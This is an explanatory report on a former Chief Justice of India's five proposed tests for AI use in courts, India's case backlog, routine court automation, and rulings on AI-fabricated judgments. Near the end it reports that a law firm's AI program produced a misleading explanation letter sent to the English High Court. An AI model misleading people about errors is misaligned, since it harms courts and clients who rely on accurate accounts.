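# Former Chief Justice Chandrachud's five tests for the use of AI in Indian courts

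## What Chandrachud proposed, and where

On 28 November 2026, DY Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India (CJI, the head of the Supreme Court and the country's judiciary), set out five tests that an artificial intelligence (AI) tool should pass before a court uses it. He was speaking on AI governance, trust and access to justice at the inaugural session of the India Law AI Tech Summit, a conference for the legal profession in New Delhi. He wanted judges to keep deciding cases and AI to take over routine work in a court system with about 5.64 crore (56.4 million) pending cases.

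Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, a report for the legal news site Bar and Bench, gives the tests in this order:

1. Human judges keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Courts do not use AI-generated probability scores in matters of personal liberty. The main example is bail, the release of an accused person before or during trial.
3. Litigants learn of any use of AI in their cases.
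4. The technology reaches people who have no digital access.
5. Secure systems and "sovereign databases" protect sensitive court data. A sovereign database is a legal database that an Indian body, rather than a foreign company, holds and controls within the country.

"A tool that passes all five deserves a place in the courtroom," Chandrachud said, and a tool that fails any of them does not. Doing well on one test cannot make up for failing another. A transcription program that is secure and leaves every decision to the judge would still fail if nobody told the parties about it. Disclosure and access depend on how a court handles a tool, so the same program could pass in one court and fail in another.

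The tests are not binding, because Chandrachud retired in November 2024 and a former judge's speech has no legal force in India. Binding rules would have to come from the institutions that run the courts, and the Supreme Court's AI Committee had already published draft Regulations in June 2026.

### The courts and the work they do

India has a single hierarchy of courts, which apply both national and state law. The district judiciary, at the base, consists of the magistrates and the civil, district and sessions judges who hold most trials and hear most first requests for bail. The High Courts, each responsible for one or more states or territories, hear appeals and supervise the courts below them. The Supreme Court in New Delhi is the final court of appeal, and under Article 141 of the Constitution the law it declares binds every other court. A trial judge who mistakes an invented Supreme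 Court ruling for a real one will therefore feel obliged to follow it.

Tribunals operate alongside this hierarchy. Statutes create them for particular fields, such as income tax or company law, and their members often include specialists who have never been judges. Tribunal rulings can still reach the High Courts or the Supreme Court on appeal or review.

Much of the present argument is about large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on large amounts of text until they can produce and transform text, for example by summarising a file, translating an order or drafting a paragraph. A model builds its answers by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can produce a citation that looks plausible but isn't real. The second test concerns a different and often much simpler tool, the risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how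 likely a person is to reoffend or to miss court. A short statistical formula is enough to produce one.

The tests also rely on a distinction between adjudicative and administrative court functions. An adjudicative function applies law to facts to settle someone's rights, liabilities or status. Administrative functions are the rest, including filing, sending notices, checking papers for defects, and listing, which means fixing when a case comes up and before whom. Software has been doing some of this administrative work for years. PIB, the Indian government's press office, lists electronic filing, electronic scrutiny of defects, digital service of summons and automated case listing among the tools that the courts' digitisation programme has introduced.

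The present Chief Justice, Surya Kant, would limit AI in much the same way. In a speech in Moscow in June 2026, reported in The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026), Kant accepted AI for translation, transcripts, administrative processes and organising information. But Kant said it "cannot determine outcomes, assess witness credibility, evaluate evidence or exercise judicial discretion", and added that the draft Regulations reflect this distinction.

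Some work falls on neither side. Chandrachud would let AI help with legal research, which feeds directly into a judgment. Scheduling is also hard to classify. Roy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* that, a week before the summit, a sitting Supreme Court judge proposed giving AI systems routine judicial work such as applications for an early hearing and procedural directions. An early hearing is formally a scheduling matter, but for someone in jail it determines how long they wait.

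### Chandrachud's record on courts and technology

Chandrachud became a judge of the Bombay High Court in 2000, chief justice of the Allahabad High Court in 2013 and a Supreme Court judge in 2016. He became India's 50th Chief Justice in November 2022 and held the office for two years. Two of his judgments are relevant to the tests. In 2017 he wrote the lead opinion in the Puttaswamy case, in which nine judges unanimously held that the Constitution protects a right to privacy. In 2020, when he granted bail to the television editor Arnab Goswami, he told the High Courts and district courts to enforce the old principle of "bail, not jail".

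He also had a long role in putting the courts online. The e-Courts project, the national programme for computerising the courts, dates from 2005 and is managed by a Supreme Court body called the e-Committee. According to BloombergQuint's *Supreme Court seeks views on live streaming and transcripts of proceedings*, the project reached 19,000 courts and had budgets of Rs 639 crore for its first phase and Rs 1,670 crore for its second. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* (Mehta and Nayak, 2026) dates the first phase to 2007–2015 and describes its work as foundational. Chandrachud chaired the e-Committee while it planned the third phase. In June 2020 the committee asked experts from three civil-society groups, Agami, DAKSH and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, to design that phase, according to its vision document (e-Committee of the Supreme Court of India, 2023). The phase's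 stated aims included linking all the country's courts and making justice accessible, cost-effective, transparent and accountable.

Chandrachud had spent years promoting court technology before his 2026 speech. His views on AI in particular have shifted more than the list of tests suggests.

On 13 April 2024, while still Chief Justice, Chandrachud addressed a conference of the Supreme Courts of India and Singapore. *CJI DY Chandrachud Advocates for Ethical AI Integration in Legal Research* (Saxena, 2024) reports his account of a bail case, Jaswinder Singh v. State of Punjab. A judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court had refused bail to a man accused of taking part in a brutal fatal assault, and had also asked ChatGPT a question. Chandrachud stressed that the answer played no part in the court's view of the merits, and that the judge wanted a broader picture of how bail law treats cruelty.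 Even so, he concluded from such instances that "we cannot avoid the question of using AI in court adjudication".

Several of the later tests already appear in that speech. Business Standard's *AI in modern processes raises complex ethical, legal considerations* records his warning that, without robust auditing, "hallucinations" (false or misleading output from an AI system) could lead to miscarriages of justice. He also warned of bias from incomplete training data and from opaque processing that hides how a system reached its result. He feared a two-tier system in which poor litigants get inferior AI help while rich clients and large firms get good AI help. The fourth test of 2026 instead concerns people whom the technology does not reach at all. SCC Online's *‘The Last 25 Years Will Be Nothing Compared to the Next 25’* (2026) lists him, between the speech and the tests, on a London panel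 about whether AI and digital justice would widen access or deepen inequality.

In August 2024 he was more optimistic about AI. Speaking at the Chandigarh Judicial Academy, he welcomed its use for case-law research, filing pleadings and reviewing contracts, and said it could "augment, but never replace" human judgment. He also repeated a remark he had heard from someone about wanting AI to do the dishes and laundry and leave art and writing alone. Sharma (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in mundane works to let lawyers augment efficiency*, also records that the Supreme Court was already using AI to help publish transcripts of arguments before its Constitution benches, the larger panels that hear constitutional questions, and a program called SUVAS to translate its judgments into regional languages. Neither use involves deciding cases, and an official answer in the Parliament of India,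 given during the third phase of e-Courts, stated that the Supreme Court used no AI tool in its decision-making.

His position in December 2025 is harder to fit with the tests. By then retired, he gave the keynote at an International Bar Association symposium on 6 December (IBA, 2025). Someone asked about countries such as the United Arab Emirates that were moving traffic offences, small claims and bounced-cheque cases entirely to AI. Bar and Bench's *AI-based resolution of cheque bounce cases is feasible* reports that Chandrachud thought India could consider doing the same for cheque cases, one of the largest categories in its backlog. His criterion was that the outcome should have no "very significant impact on basic or fundamental human rights".

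He judged other disputes by the same measure. He said housing and rent cases had to stay under human supervision because a tenant might lose a home. For motor accident claims, he suggested an optional scheme in which an instant AI award would bind the insurer, while the victim could accept it or go to a judge. He pointed to Delhi's virtual courts, which had taken over routine traffic cases and freed dozens of magistrates for other work. He acknowledged that, for the sake of speed, India might have to "allow for some degree of injustice within the system", because otherwise the effort to correct every error would leave every court dysfunctional.

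That is a case for letting AI decide some disputes, but the first test, as Jha reports it, has no exception for small or repetitive ones. The cheque example is also hard to reconcile with the second test, since writing a cheque that bounces for lack of funds can be a criminal offence in India and can lead to prison. Perhaps he had changed his mind in the intervening year, as he may have hinted at the summit when he introduced his preference for dull uses of AI with "I have come to think". Or he may have meant the tests for tools inside ordinary courtrooms and would still accept a separate automated track for minor claims. The reports of the speech do not make this clear. Other judges still find the automated track attractive. Joymalya Bagchi, the judge whose proposal Roy reported, also wanted round-the-clock AI courts for divorces by mutual consent.

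### How the reports of the speech differ

No transcript or recording of the summit speech appears to be public, so the wording of each test is known only from press summaries. The two full lists are in Jha's summary and in a report by the news agency IANS, which Prokerala published as *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026). They give the same topics in the same order, but their wording differs in ways that would matter to anyone trying to apply the tests.

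Jha calls the five points tests and quotes the rule that a tool must pass them all, while IANS calls them "guiding principles" and omits the rule. A court can weigh principles against each other, and might accept a little less transparency in return for much faster hearings, but it must exclude a tool that fails any one of the tests. The sentence Jha quotes from Chandrachud supports reading the points as tests.

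The IANS list is also looser. Jha reports a ban on probability scores in liberty cases, where IANS lists "protection of individual liberty". Jha's third test requires that litigants learn of AI use in their own cases. The IANS version is "transparency regarding AI deployment", which a court might satisfy by publishing a list of its software. Jha includes sovereign databases in the fifth test, while IANS reports them separately from the five points, along with a call for AI models developed in India. A secure system that relies on a foreign company's legal database may therefore fail Jha's version of the tests but could pass the IANS version, under which Chandrachud would merely prefer an Indian one.

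IANS is the better source for his reasoning. It quotes him as saying that "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one", and that trouble begins when someone asks the technology to do something more interesting. His examples of boring work were transcription, translation, listing and checking for procedural defects. On the first test, he said, "A human being decides and signs." He also wanted people to verify every AI-generated citation, translation and piece of research. This duty is especially important because none of the five tests is specifically about accuracy.

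Jagran's Hindi report *एआई को सौंपें कोर्ट के 'नीरस' काम* ("Hand the courts' 'dull' work to AI", 2026) traces the 5.64 crore figure to a statement by the law minister in July. It also reports that Chandrachud called a translation no human has checked little more than a "rumour" about the judgment. Deshbandhu (2026), also in Hindi, opens with the time judges lose to routine tasks, whereas Jha's headline is about bail.

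The Telugu account, which Andhrajyothy (2026) ran under a headline meaning that judges must decide even if they take AI's help, gives the widest version of the liberty test. It reports that Chandrachud rules out AI for granting bail and for deciding whether a witness is credible, whether or not a score is involved. Andhrajyothy also reports two proposals that neither Jha nor IANS mentions: AI training for district judges and audits of court AI systems by independent bodies. The audits bear on the pass-all rule because someone has to decide whether a tool has passed, and it is not obvious that the court that wants to use the tool should decide.

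## The backlog and the routine work AI could take over

### Where 5.64 crore comes from

Chandrachud took the figure of 5.64 crore from a written reply that the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, gave to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 23 July 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026), the figure covers the Supreme Court, the 25 High Courts and the district and subordinate courts. It excludes tribunals.

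Meghwal took the number from the National Judicial Data Grid, a public dashboard that, according to PIB, tracks cases and orders in real time. The Grid draws on the entries that courts make in their own case software, as the think tank IMPRI explains in *National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG)*, so its totals move whenever a court registers, decides or corrects a case. On 23 July it showed 80,660 High Court cases more than 30 years old. Five days later Thyagarajan, in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026), reported 80,634, along with this division by tier:

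| Courts | Pending cases | Share of total | Older than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| District and subordinate courts | 49.8 million (4.98 crore) | 88% | 81,275 |
| High Courts | 6.38 million | 11% | 80,634 |
| Supreme Court | 95,936 | 0.2% | 26 |

Almost nine in ten pending cases are in the district courts. The High Courts have about an eighth as many, but nearly the same number that are more than 30 years old. Two-thirds of the cases that old in the High Courts, 53,787, are in the Allahabad High Court. Across all the High Courts, 46% of pending cases are more than five years old and a quarter are more than ten. In the Supreme Court, about half are more than a year old and a tenth are more than ten years old.

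The best figures on how long district court cases have been pending are older. The News Minute's *India's judiciary choked by vacancies, delays, and gender gaps* (2025) reports that in January 2025, 46% of district cases and 61% of High Court cases had been pending for more than three years. Common Cause's *The State of the Judiciary* puts both shares above 50% for the same month.

Thyagarajan's figures do not divide the cases by type, but other extracts from the Grid suggest that most are criminal. ThePrint's *'Tareekh pe tareekh' is not it* (2025) covers nearly 2 crore district cases for which courts had recorded a reason for delay, and about 1.51 crore of them, or three-quarters, were criminal. Delhi's trial courts had over 1.58 million pending cases in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Over 15.8 lakh cases pending in Delhi trial courts* (2026). Just over a million were before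 magistrates, who try less serious offences, and another 292,670 were miscellaneous criminal applications. There were 96,495 civil suits and 40,964 cases in the sessions courts, which try the most serious crimes. The mix will differ elsewhere, but most of Delhi's backlog consists of minor criminal matters, the kind of work people have in mind when they propose automation.

Lalit Bhasin, president of the Society of Indian Law Firms, said at the same summit that pending cases had crossed six crore. Jha records no source for the number, but Bhasin was most likely rounding up a more recent count. Two weeks before the summit, Mohanty (2026), in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*, put the total above 5.8 crore. That would be a rise of 16 lakh (1.6 million) from Chandrachud's 5.64 crore in under four months, nearly twice the average pace of the preceding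 years, so the two counts may not cover quite the same cases. Either way, Chandrachud's figure was four months old when he used it, and the true number in November was probably higher.

### How many judges there are

Jagran reports that Chandrachud also said India has 15 judges per million people and that district judges carry an average of 2,200 cases each. Both figures appear in the India Justice Report 2025, which ranks states on how well they deliver justice and is summarised in The Week's *Only 15 judges per million population in the country* (2025). BOOM's *Too Few Judges, Too Many Cases* (2025) confirms that the legal-aid figure he used is in the same report, so he very probably took all three from there.

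The two figures are consistent. The India Justice Report counted 21,285 judges for 1.4 billion people, or 15.2 per million. Excluding Supreme Court and High Court judges leaves about 20,500 in the district courts. At 2,200 cases each, they would have had 4.5 crore cases in total, which fits the report's count of just over 5 crore for the district and High Courts together in January 2025.

The workload figure is now out of date. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) reports 21,841 judges across all courts in 2025, which leaves about 21,000 in the district courts. The July 2026 district backlog therefore comes to nearly 2,400 cases per judge. Judges in the Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh High Courts have far more, at 15,000 each according to BOOM.

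Early in 2026, Meghwal gave the Rajya Sabha a higher official ratio of about 22 judges per million people. Deccan Herald reported that his ministry divides the number of sanctioned posts by the population in the 2011 census, which counts vacant posts and ignores fifteen years of population growth. The figure of 15 better reflects how many judges are available to litigants waiting for a hearing. Common Cause calculates that filling all 26,927 posts approved in January 2025 would raise the ratio to only 19. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended 50 in 1987.

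About a quarter of High Court posts are empty. NDTV's *Indian Judicial System Struggles With Only 22 Judges Per Million People* lists 814 judges for 1,122 posts earlier in 2026, which leaves 308 vacancies, and *India's High Courts Need More Judges* (Bansal, 2026) reports 295 on 1 November. For the district courts, Mohanty's headline gives 7,300 vacancies, but the summary below it gives "more than 2,000". The larger figure is more believable because Mohanty also puts vacancies at nearly 25% of posts, and 2,000 would be less than a tenth.

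Naik, in *A decade of judicial vacancies* (2026), found that between 20% and 29% of district posts were vacant throughout 2015–2025. Part of the recent rise comes from Maharashtra, which increased its sanctioned strength from 2,442 posts to 5,471 in a single year without finding judges for the new posts. Nearly 60% of the state's posts are now vacant, but adding those posts didn't reduce the number of sitting judges.

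Business Standard's series avoids this difficulty because it compares working judges with pending cases. The number of judges rose by 6% between 2019 and 2025, but the number per million pending cases fell from 555 to 403, so the average judge's caseload grew from about 1,800 to about 2,480. In August 2026 the same paper reported that the Lok Sabha, Parliament's lower house, had passed a bill to raise the number of judges on the Supreme Court, which holds 0.2% of the backlog, from 33 to 37.

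### The argument for boring AI

Chandrachud linked this shortage to how judges spend their time. In Prokerala's report, he calls it a tragedy that Indian judges devote their days to "work which should least occupy their time". This is why he prefers boring uses of AI. If there are too few judges and chores take up much of their day, a machine that does the chores is worth having even if it never judges anything.

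Another reason to give AI routine work is that someone can usually check the results, though the press reports do not attribute this reason to him. A clerk can compare a transcript with the recording or confirm that a signature is missing. There is no equivalent record for checking whether an accused person should have got bail.

Chandrachud's argument is weaker on who does the routine work. Jagran reports him saying that translation, transcription and defect checks waste the largest part of judges' time, but court staff already do much of this work. Vivek Narayan Sharma (2026), in *Justice delayed before justice begins*, also complains that judges manage procedure when they should be deciding cases, but he lists different tasks, namely fresh summonses, proof that a notice reached the other side, late pleadings, compliance reports and requests for adjournment. A tool saves judges' time only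 if it takes over work that judges were doing, and the tools differ a good deal in how much of that work they take over.

### Transcription

The two main kinds of speech that trial courts put in writing are testimony and judges' orders. In a typical Indian courtroom, the judge restates the witness's answer and a stenographer or typist takes it down. If no typist is free, the judge may write it out by hand. Judges dictate their orders and later correct a typed draft.

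Speech-to-text software replaces the typing and produces a draft within seconds. Someone then has to check the draft against what the speaker said before the witness or the judge signs it.

Speech-to-text software can save judges time when recording testimony, because they no longer have to pause after each answer and dictate a version of it. It saves less time on orders than it appears to, because a judge who already has a stenographer spends as long dictating to software as to a person. The typed draft does arrive sooner, and the stenographer has less work. Judges who have been writing by hand gain the most.

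Transcription errors often involve small words. If a model drops the "not" from "I did not see him", it reverses the evidence, and the sentence still reads normally. Accents, several people speaking at once and witnesses who switch between languages make such mistakes more likely. If the witness speaks Malayalam and the court keeps its record in English, the software must translate as well as transcribe. The witness may be unable to read the result, which leaves only the judge and the lawyers to check it. Judges hearing an appeal years later will normally rely on the written record without hearing the witness.

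Kerala has gone furthest. The state's High Court adopted an AI policy in 2025 and now requires courts across the state to use Adalat AI, a transcription tool, when they record witness statements, Jagran reported four days before the summit. The central government's software agency has built a voice-to-text program for orders, called Digital Courts 2.1, and its legal research assistant is still in pilot testing, according to IANS's *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). The Supreme Court's AI transcripts of constitutional hearings give the public a record of the argument in a handful of large cases, but they don't speed up trials.

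Measured results are scarce. Neither Kerala's order nor the launch of Digital Courts 2.1 seems to have come with public figures on minutes saved per witness, corrections per page or cases finished. Kerala's rule also makes the effect harder to measure because it applies statewide, leaving no courts in the state outside the rule for comparison. Researchers would have to compare Kerala's courts with their own earlier records or with courts in a neighbouring state.

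The funding is also modest. IANS reports that the third phase of e-Courts sets aside Rs 53.57 crore for future technology, including AI. That is under 1% of the phase's total budget, which IMPRI gives as Rs 7,210 crore, and roughly Rs 24,500 for each judge in the country.

### Checking filings for defects

A new case reaches a judge only after the registry, the court's administrative office, has accepted the papers. According to *Beyond Efficiency* (Yogesh D., 2026), registry officials currently read each filing for procedural and documentary defects, such as an unsigned page, a missing annexure or too small a court fee. They return defective filings to the lawyer, who corrects and resubmits them for another check.

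An automated checker compares the documents and their metadata with the court's list of requirements and flags whatever does not match. Optical character recognition must first turn scanned pages into text. The check would help most if it ran while the lawyer was still uploading, because the lawyer could then replace an illegible page the same evening. The Supreme Court has been testing such a tool, which it developed with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The court could easily measure from its own records how the tool affects the time from filing to registration, but here too published results are hard to find.

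Registry staff and lawyers get almost all of the time saved. Cases may reach the judge sooner, but the judge has no more time than before to hear them.

Yogesh D. objects that such a checker can itself create delay. Software applies a rule rigidly where an experienced official might see that an odd-looking document is in order. A faint scan or an unfamiliar regional format can be mistaken for a defect. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 sound filings a month and wrongly flags 2% of them. Two hundred litigants then have to answer a mistaken objection before a judge will see their case. For someone who needs an order to stop an eviction on Monday, it may come too late. Large law firms would probably face fewer of these errors, since they have good scanners and staff who know what the software accepts.

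The obvious remedy is to have the tool flag filings and an official decide whether to object, with a quick way for the lawyer to dispute a flag. This would use up some of the time saved, though much less than half if the tool passes most filings correctly. The first of Chandrachud's tests, at least in Jha's wording, would not require this remedy, because the test protects judicial decisions and a registry objection is not a judicial decision.

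### Deciding which case comes up

Each court publishes a cause list, the schedule of cases for the day. The chief justice of a High Court decides which judges hear which kinds of case, and staff then fill the lists. In trial courts, the judge usually sets the next date at the end of each hearing, fitting it into an already overfull diary.

According to Yogesh D.'s summary, the third phase of e-Courts is meant to replace this manual process with automated lists that draw on court data. A listing tool would take each case's age, type and stage from the court's software, apply criteria for urgency, estimate the length of the hearing, and propose a running order. In principle it could also detect that a witness has no proof of summons, or that a lawyer is due in two courtrooms at the same time, and move the case early enough to avoid a wasted hearing.

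Automated listing could save more judicial time than either of the other tools, but its failures are the hardest to see. Yogesh D. warns that a system trained on past lists may reproduce their disparities and keep neglecting the kinds of cases that courts used to neglect. A petitioner who waits eight months can't easily tell whether the list was full or the software ranked the case low. Yogesh D. does not measure whether listing software reproduces past disparities, but the mechanism is plausible.

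A listing program can disadvantage some litigants even if its data is unbiased. If it is set to maximise disposals, it will favour short, simple, recent cases because those finish fastest. The total backlog will fall while the 53,787 cases in Allahabad that are more than thirty years old continue to wait. If it is set to take the oldest cases first, the backlog will probably grow. Neither instruction is technically wrong, but choosing between them means deciding who waits, which is uncomfortable to treat as mere administration. Justice Bagchi's proposal to give AI the applications for early hearing would involve it further in that decision.

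### What a tenth of a judge's time would buy

Whether any of this shrinks the backlog depends on simple bookkeeping:

backlog at the end of the year = backlog at the start + new filings − disposals

A disposal is any case that the court finishes, whether by judgment, settlement or withdrawal. Tools that save judges' time affect only the number of disposals.

A judge who works 200 hours a month and spends two hours on each case disposes of 100 cases a month. If software took over 10% of the work, each case would need 1.8 hours of the judge's time. The judge could then dispose of about 111 cases in the same 200 hours, an increase of about 11%.

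That is the maximum gain, reached only if the judge spends every freed hour on cases, checking the software's output takes no time, and each extra case is ready to be heard. If checking takes up half of the time saved, a case needs 1.9 hours and the gain drops to about 5%.

In a hypothetical example with plausible numbers, a court receives 100,000 cases a year, disposes of 95,000 and has 250,000 waiting, so its backlog grows by 5,000 a year. With the full 11% gain, it would dispose of about 105,600 cases a year, and the backlog would shrink by 5,600 a year, taking some 45 years to clear. With the 5% gain, it would dispose of 100,000 cases a year, as many as it receives, and the backlog would stay the same.

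Stopping the backlog's growth would still be an achievement, since pending cases rose by nearly 20% between 2020 and 2024, according to The News Minute. But filling the vacant posts would do more. Going from the 21,285 judges of January 2025 to the full 26,927 would add 26% to judicial working time, more than twice the most that AI tools could add. It would also cost far more in salaries, courtrooms and staff, and cases that are not ready would limit what the new judges could do, just as they would limit the use of hours freed by AI.

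### Why cases wait

On the Data Grid, courts often attribute delays to problems that no amount of judicial time would fix. ThePrint's list of common reasons in the district courts includes unavailable lawyers and cases under a stay, an order that halts proceedings even if the trial judge has time to hear them. The Pioneer found that the same two reasons, along with procedural delays, were the most common in Delhi.

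These records deserve some caution because ThePrint's analysis covers nearly 2 crore cases, well under half of the district backlog, and the courts themselves choose which reason to record. A court has little incentive to write that its own list was too long. Still, the records agree with Sharma's account, in which cases spend years on unserved notices and piecemeal pleadings before a judge hears any argument on the dispute itself, then more years as witnesses fail to appear and lawyers ask for another date.

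A day of evidence in a criminal trial needs the prosecutor, the defence lawyer, the accused and the witness all in the room. If, to use invented numbers again, each attends 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four are present on only 41% of days. Raising the witness's attendance to 90% increases that share to 46%. This is a gain of one-eighth, slightly more than the most that could be gained by saving a tenth of the judge's time. These figures suggest that a simple program for delivering summonses and confirming attendance may help more than a sophisticated one for typing.

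Governance Now's *More judges will not fix courts without better court work practices* (2026) accepts that India must fill its vacancies, but argues that extra capacity will not reduce delay unless courts change how they schedule cases, move files, control adjournments and assign responsibility for old cases. The same applies to capacity that comes from software. The argument also supports Chandrachud's case, because scheduling is one of the boring tasks on his list. But software cannot make a judge willing to refuse repeated adjournments to a lawyer who regularly appears in the same courtroom.

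S. R. Singh, a retired judge of the Allahabad High Court, told Mohanty that the process of replacing judges starts only after they leave, although everyone knows their retirement dates years in advance. The file then moves between the High Court's senior judges, the law ministry, the Intelligence Bureau and the Supreme Court's senior judges, often for one to three years. In his reply to Parliament, as reported by The New Indian Express, Meghwal attributed the backlog to complex facts, the nature of the evidence and the cooperation of lawyers, investigators, witnesses and litigants, and added that disposing of cases is exclusively the judiciary's business. The reported causes do not include vacancies, which the government shares responsibility for filling.

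The backlog also depends on how many cases are filed, which gets less attention. Government departments are by most accounts the country's biggest litigants, and officials who refuse a pension without giving reasons, or routinely appeal every loss, create cases that no courtroom tool will prevent. Hindustan Times' *India should use AI to declutter its complex, messy legal system* (2026) argues for using AI earlier, to improve decisions and prevent avoidable disputes before they lead to litigation. Bhasin wanted more online dispute resolution and negotiated settlement for much the same reason.

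AI could also increase filings. The same language models that might explain to a tenant why a claim is hopeless can draft the claim in a minute, and more people will file petitions if writing one costs almost nothing. Some will have good cases but could never afford a lawyer. In the invented court above, a 5% rise in filings would cancel nearly all of the yearly reduction in the backlog from the judges' saved time.

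## Fabricated judgments and the duty to check AI output

Legal research is the riskiest of the routine tasks that Chandrachud would give to AI, and he used two cases to show what can go wrong. According to Andhrajyothy's account, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh relied on four Supreme Court judgments that do not exist, and a tribunal cited genuine Supreme Court judgments but quoted paragraphs they do not contain. Neither that account nor Jagran's names the cases. From the court records, they appear to be *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* and *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, although the tribunal in the second case also cited some nonexistent judgments.

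### The Vijayawada order

The Andhra Pradesh case began as a property suit before a junior civil judge in Vijayawada. In December 2024 the High Court ordered the appointment of an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports to the court. The commissioner was to find out whether the disputed land lay within a plot that one of the defendants had bought, and reported in July 2025. The defendants asked the trial judge to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had gone without the surveyor the High Court had required. On 19 August 2025 the judge refused, citing four Supreme Court decisions.

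In *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, the High Court's ruling on the defendants' challenge, Tilhari recounts how the mistake came to light. The defendants' lawyer searched for the four decisions by reference and by party name and found none of them. The High Court asked the trial judge for an explanation. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed the references it displayed were genuine, and had not intended to misquote anything. When she finally looked for the judgments in law journals and official databases, she couldn't find them either. One of the four references gives the year as 1071, possibly a typo for 1971, but anyone who had tried to look it up would have noticed a problem.

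The High Court accepted her explanation and, on 21 January 2026, let her order stand. Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari reasoned that non-existent citations are a ground for setting aside an order only if they led the judge to misstate or misapply the law.

The defendants went to the Supreme Court, where Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took a much harsher view. In their interim order of 27 February, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they wrote that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, and that legal consequences would follow. They barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report in the meantime. They also sought the views of the government's two senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates advocates, and appointed senior lawyer Shyam Divan to assist the court. They did not decide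 what the consequences would be or who would face them.

### The company law tribunal

The same two judges decided the second case, the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), on 2 July 2026. The bank had lent money to a power distribution company, and Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed the loan. When the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the Mumbai bench of the National Company Law Tribunal (NCLT), which handles corporate insolvency, to start insolvency proceedings against the guarantor. The NCLT agreed in August 2024. A suspended director of Essel Infraprojects appealed, arguing among other things that a corporate restructuring had moved the guarantee to a different company. The appellate tribunal dismissed the appeal in September 2025 and repeated the NCLT's six citations in its decision.

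In the Supreme Court, the director's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, pointed out that the citations were probably AI-generated. The judges examined all six themselves. The last column of the table adds the simplest check that would have exposed each citation.

| Citation in the NCLT's order | What the Supreme Court found | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate | No such citation | Look up the reference |
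| V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications | No such citation | Look up the reference |
| Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India | No such citation | Look up the reference |
| State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure | Reference belongs to a real judgment between other parties; paragraph invented | Compare the party names |
| Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India | Correct citation; paragraph invented | Search the judgment for the quoted words |
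| Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty | Correct citation; paragraph invented | Search the judgment for the quoted words |

Chandrachud's description of the tribunal's mistake therefore fits the last two or three rows. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of these rulings and that the NCLT had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal reviewing the order did not notice the mistake.

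The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions without ruling on who was right about the guarantee. It sent the bank's application back to the NCLT for a fresh decision, preferably within two weeks, and ordered the parties to maintain the status quo until then.

### Whether a fake citation undoes the decision

The July judgment, given in an insolvency case, held that any decision resting on fabricated precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material had any direct bearing on the result. Even an "iota" of such material is enough. This rules out the approach the High Court had taken in January, under which a correct decision could stand despite a fake citation.

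The insolvency case shows how much difference this makes. The appellate tribunal had also relied on clause 8 of the guarantee, under which the guarantee would survive an amalgamation of the guarantor. On the High Court's approach, the bank could have argued that the contract was enough to support the order without the six citations. The Supreme Court did not consider whether it was, and the bank, which said it had nothing to do with the fakes, lost an order it had held for 22 months.

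So strict a rule makes sense because nobody can reliably reconstruct how much an imaginary precedent influenced a judge, and a judge who could always say "I would have decided the same way" would have little reason to check. But the rule also gives any losing party a reason to search an old order for one bad reference, however harmless, and courts with crores of pending cases will have to hear some disputes again. The strict rule is probably better than a lenient one while checks are so patchy, though it makes a blameless litigant suffer for the court's carelessness.

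According to the Court, an advocate who cites fabricated judgments without verifying them commits misconduct, while a judge who relies on them commits "a serious lapse". The Court told the Bar Council to set up a committee and prescribe disciplinary action for advocates, but laid down no comparable procedure for judges or tribunal members. Yet the fake judgments in the Vijayawada case came from the judge herself, and the bank in the Mumbai case attributed them to the tribunal's own research.

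### Other incidents

Lawyers and litigants have often made the same mistake. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court found non-existent judgments in a compilation, the bundle of authorities that a party hands to the judges. According to Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*, the lawyer who filed it tried to blame the clients and claimed not to know what was in it. The Court had announced zero tolerance three months earlier.

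In January 2026 the Bombay High Court inferred that a chatbot had written a party's submissions because they had green tick marks, bullet points and a lot of repetition. The party relied on a case without supplying a reference or a copy. Tilhari cites this ruling along with two English ones from 2025. In one, a claim for £89.4 million, the papers contained 45 citations. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the others lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. In the other, a solicitor appealing against his regulator cited about 25 authorities that nobody could find. He denied using AI and said he had searched Google, but eventually admitted that he had never checked the authorities.

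Fabricated material can get past several layers of review, even at a large firm. The Supreme Court describes in a footnote how a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons, a big British firm, accepted a fake statutory quotation produced by the firm's own AI program, and the supervising partners missed it. When the English High Court queried the text, the firm sent a letter with a misleading explanation that the software had also produced.

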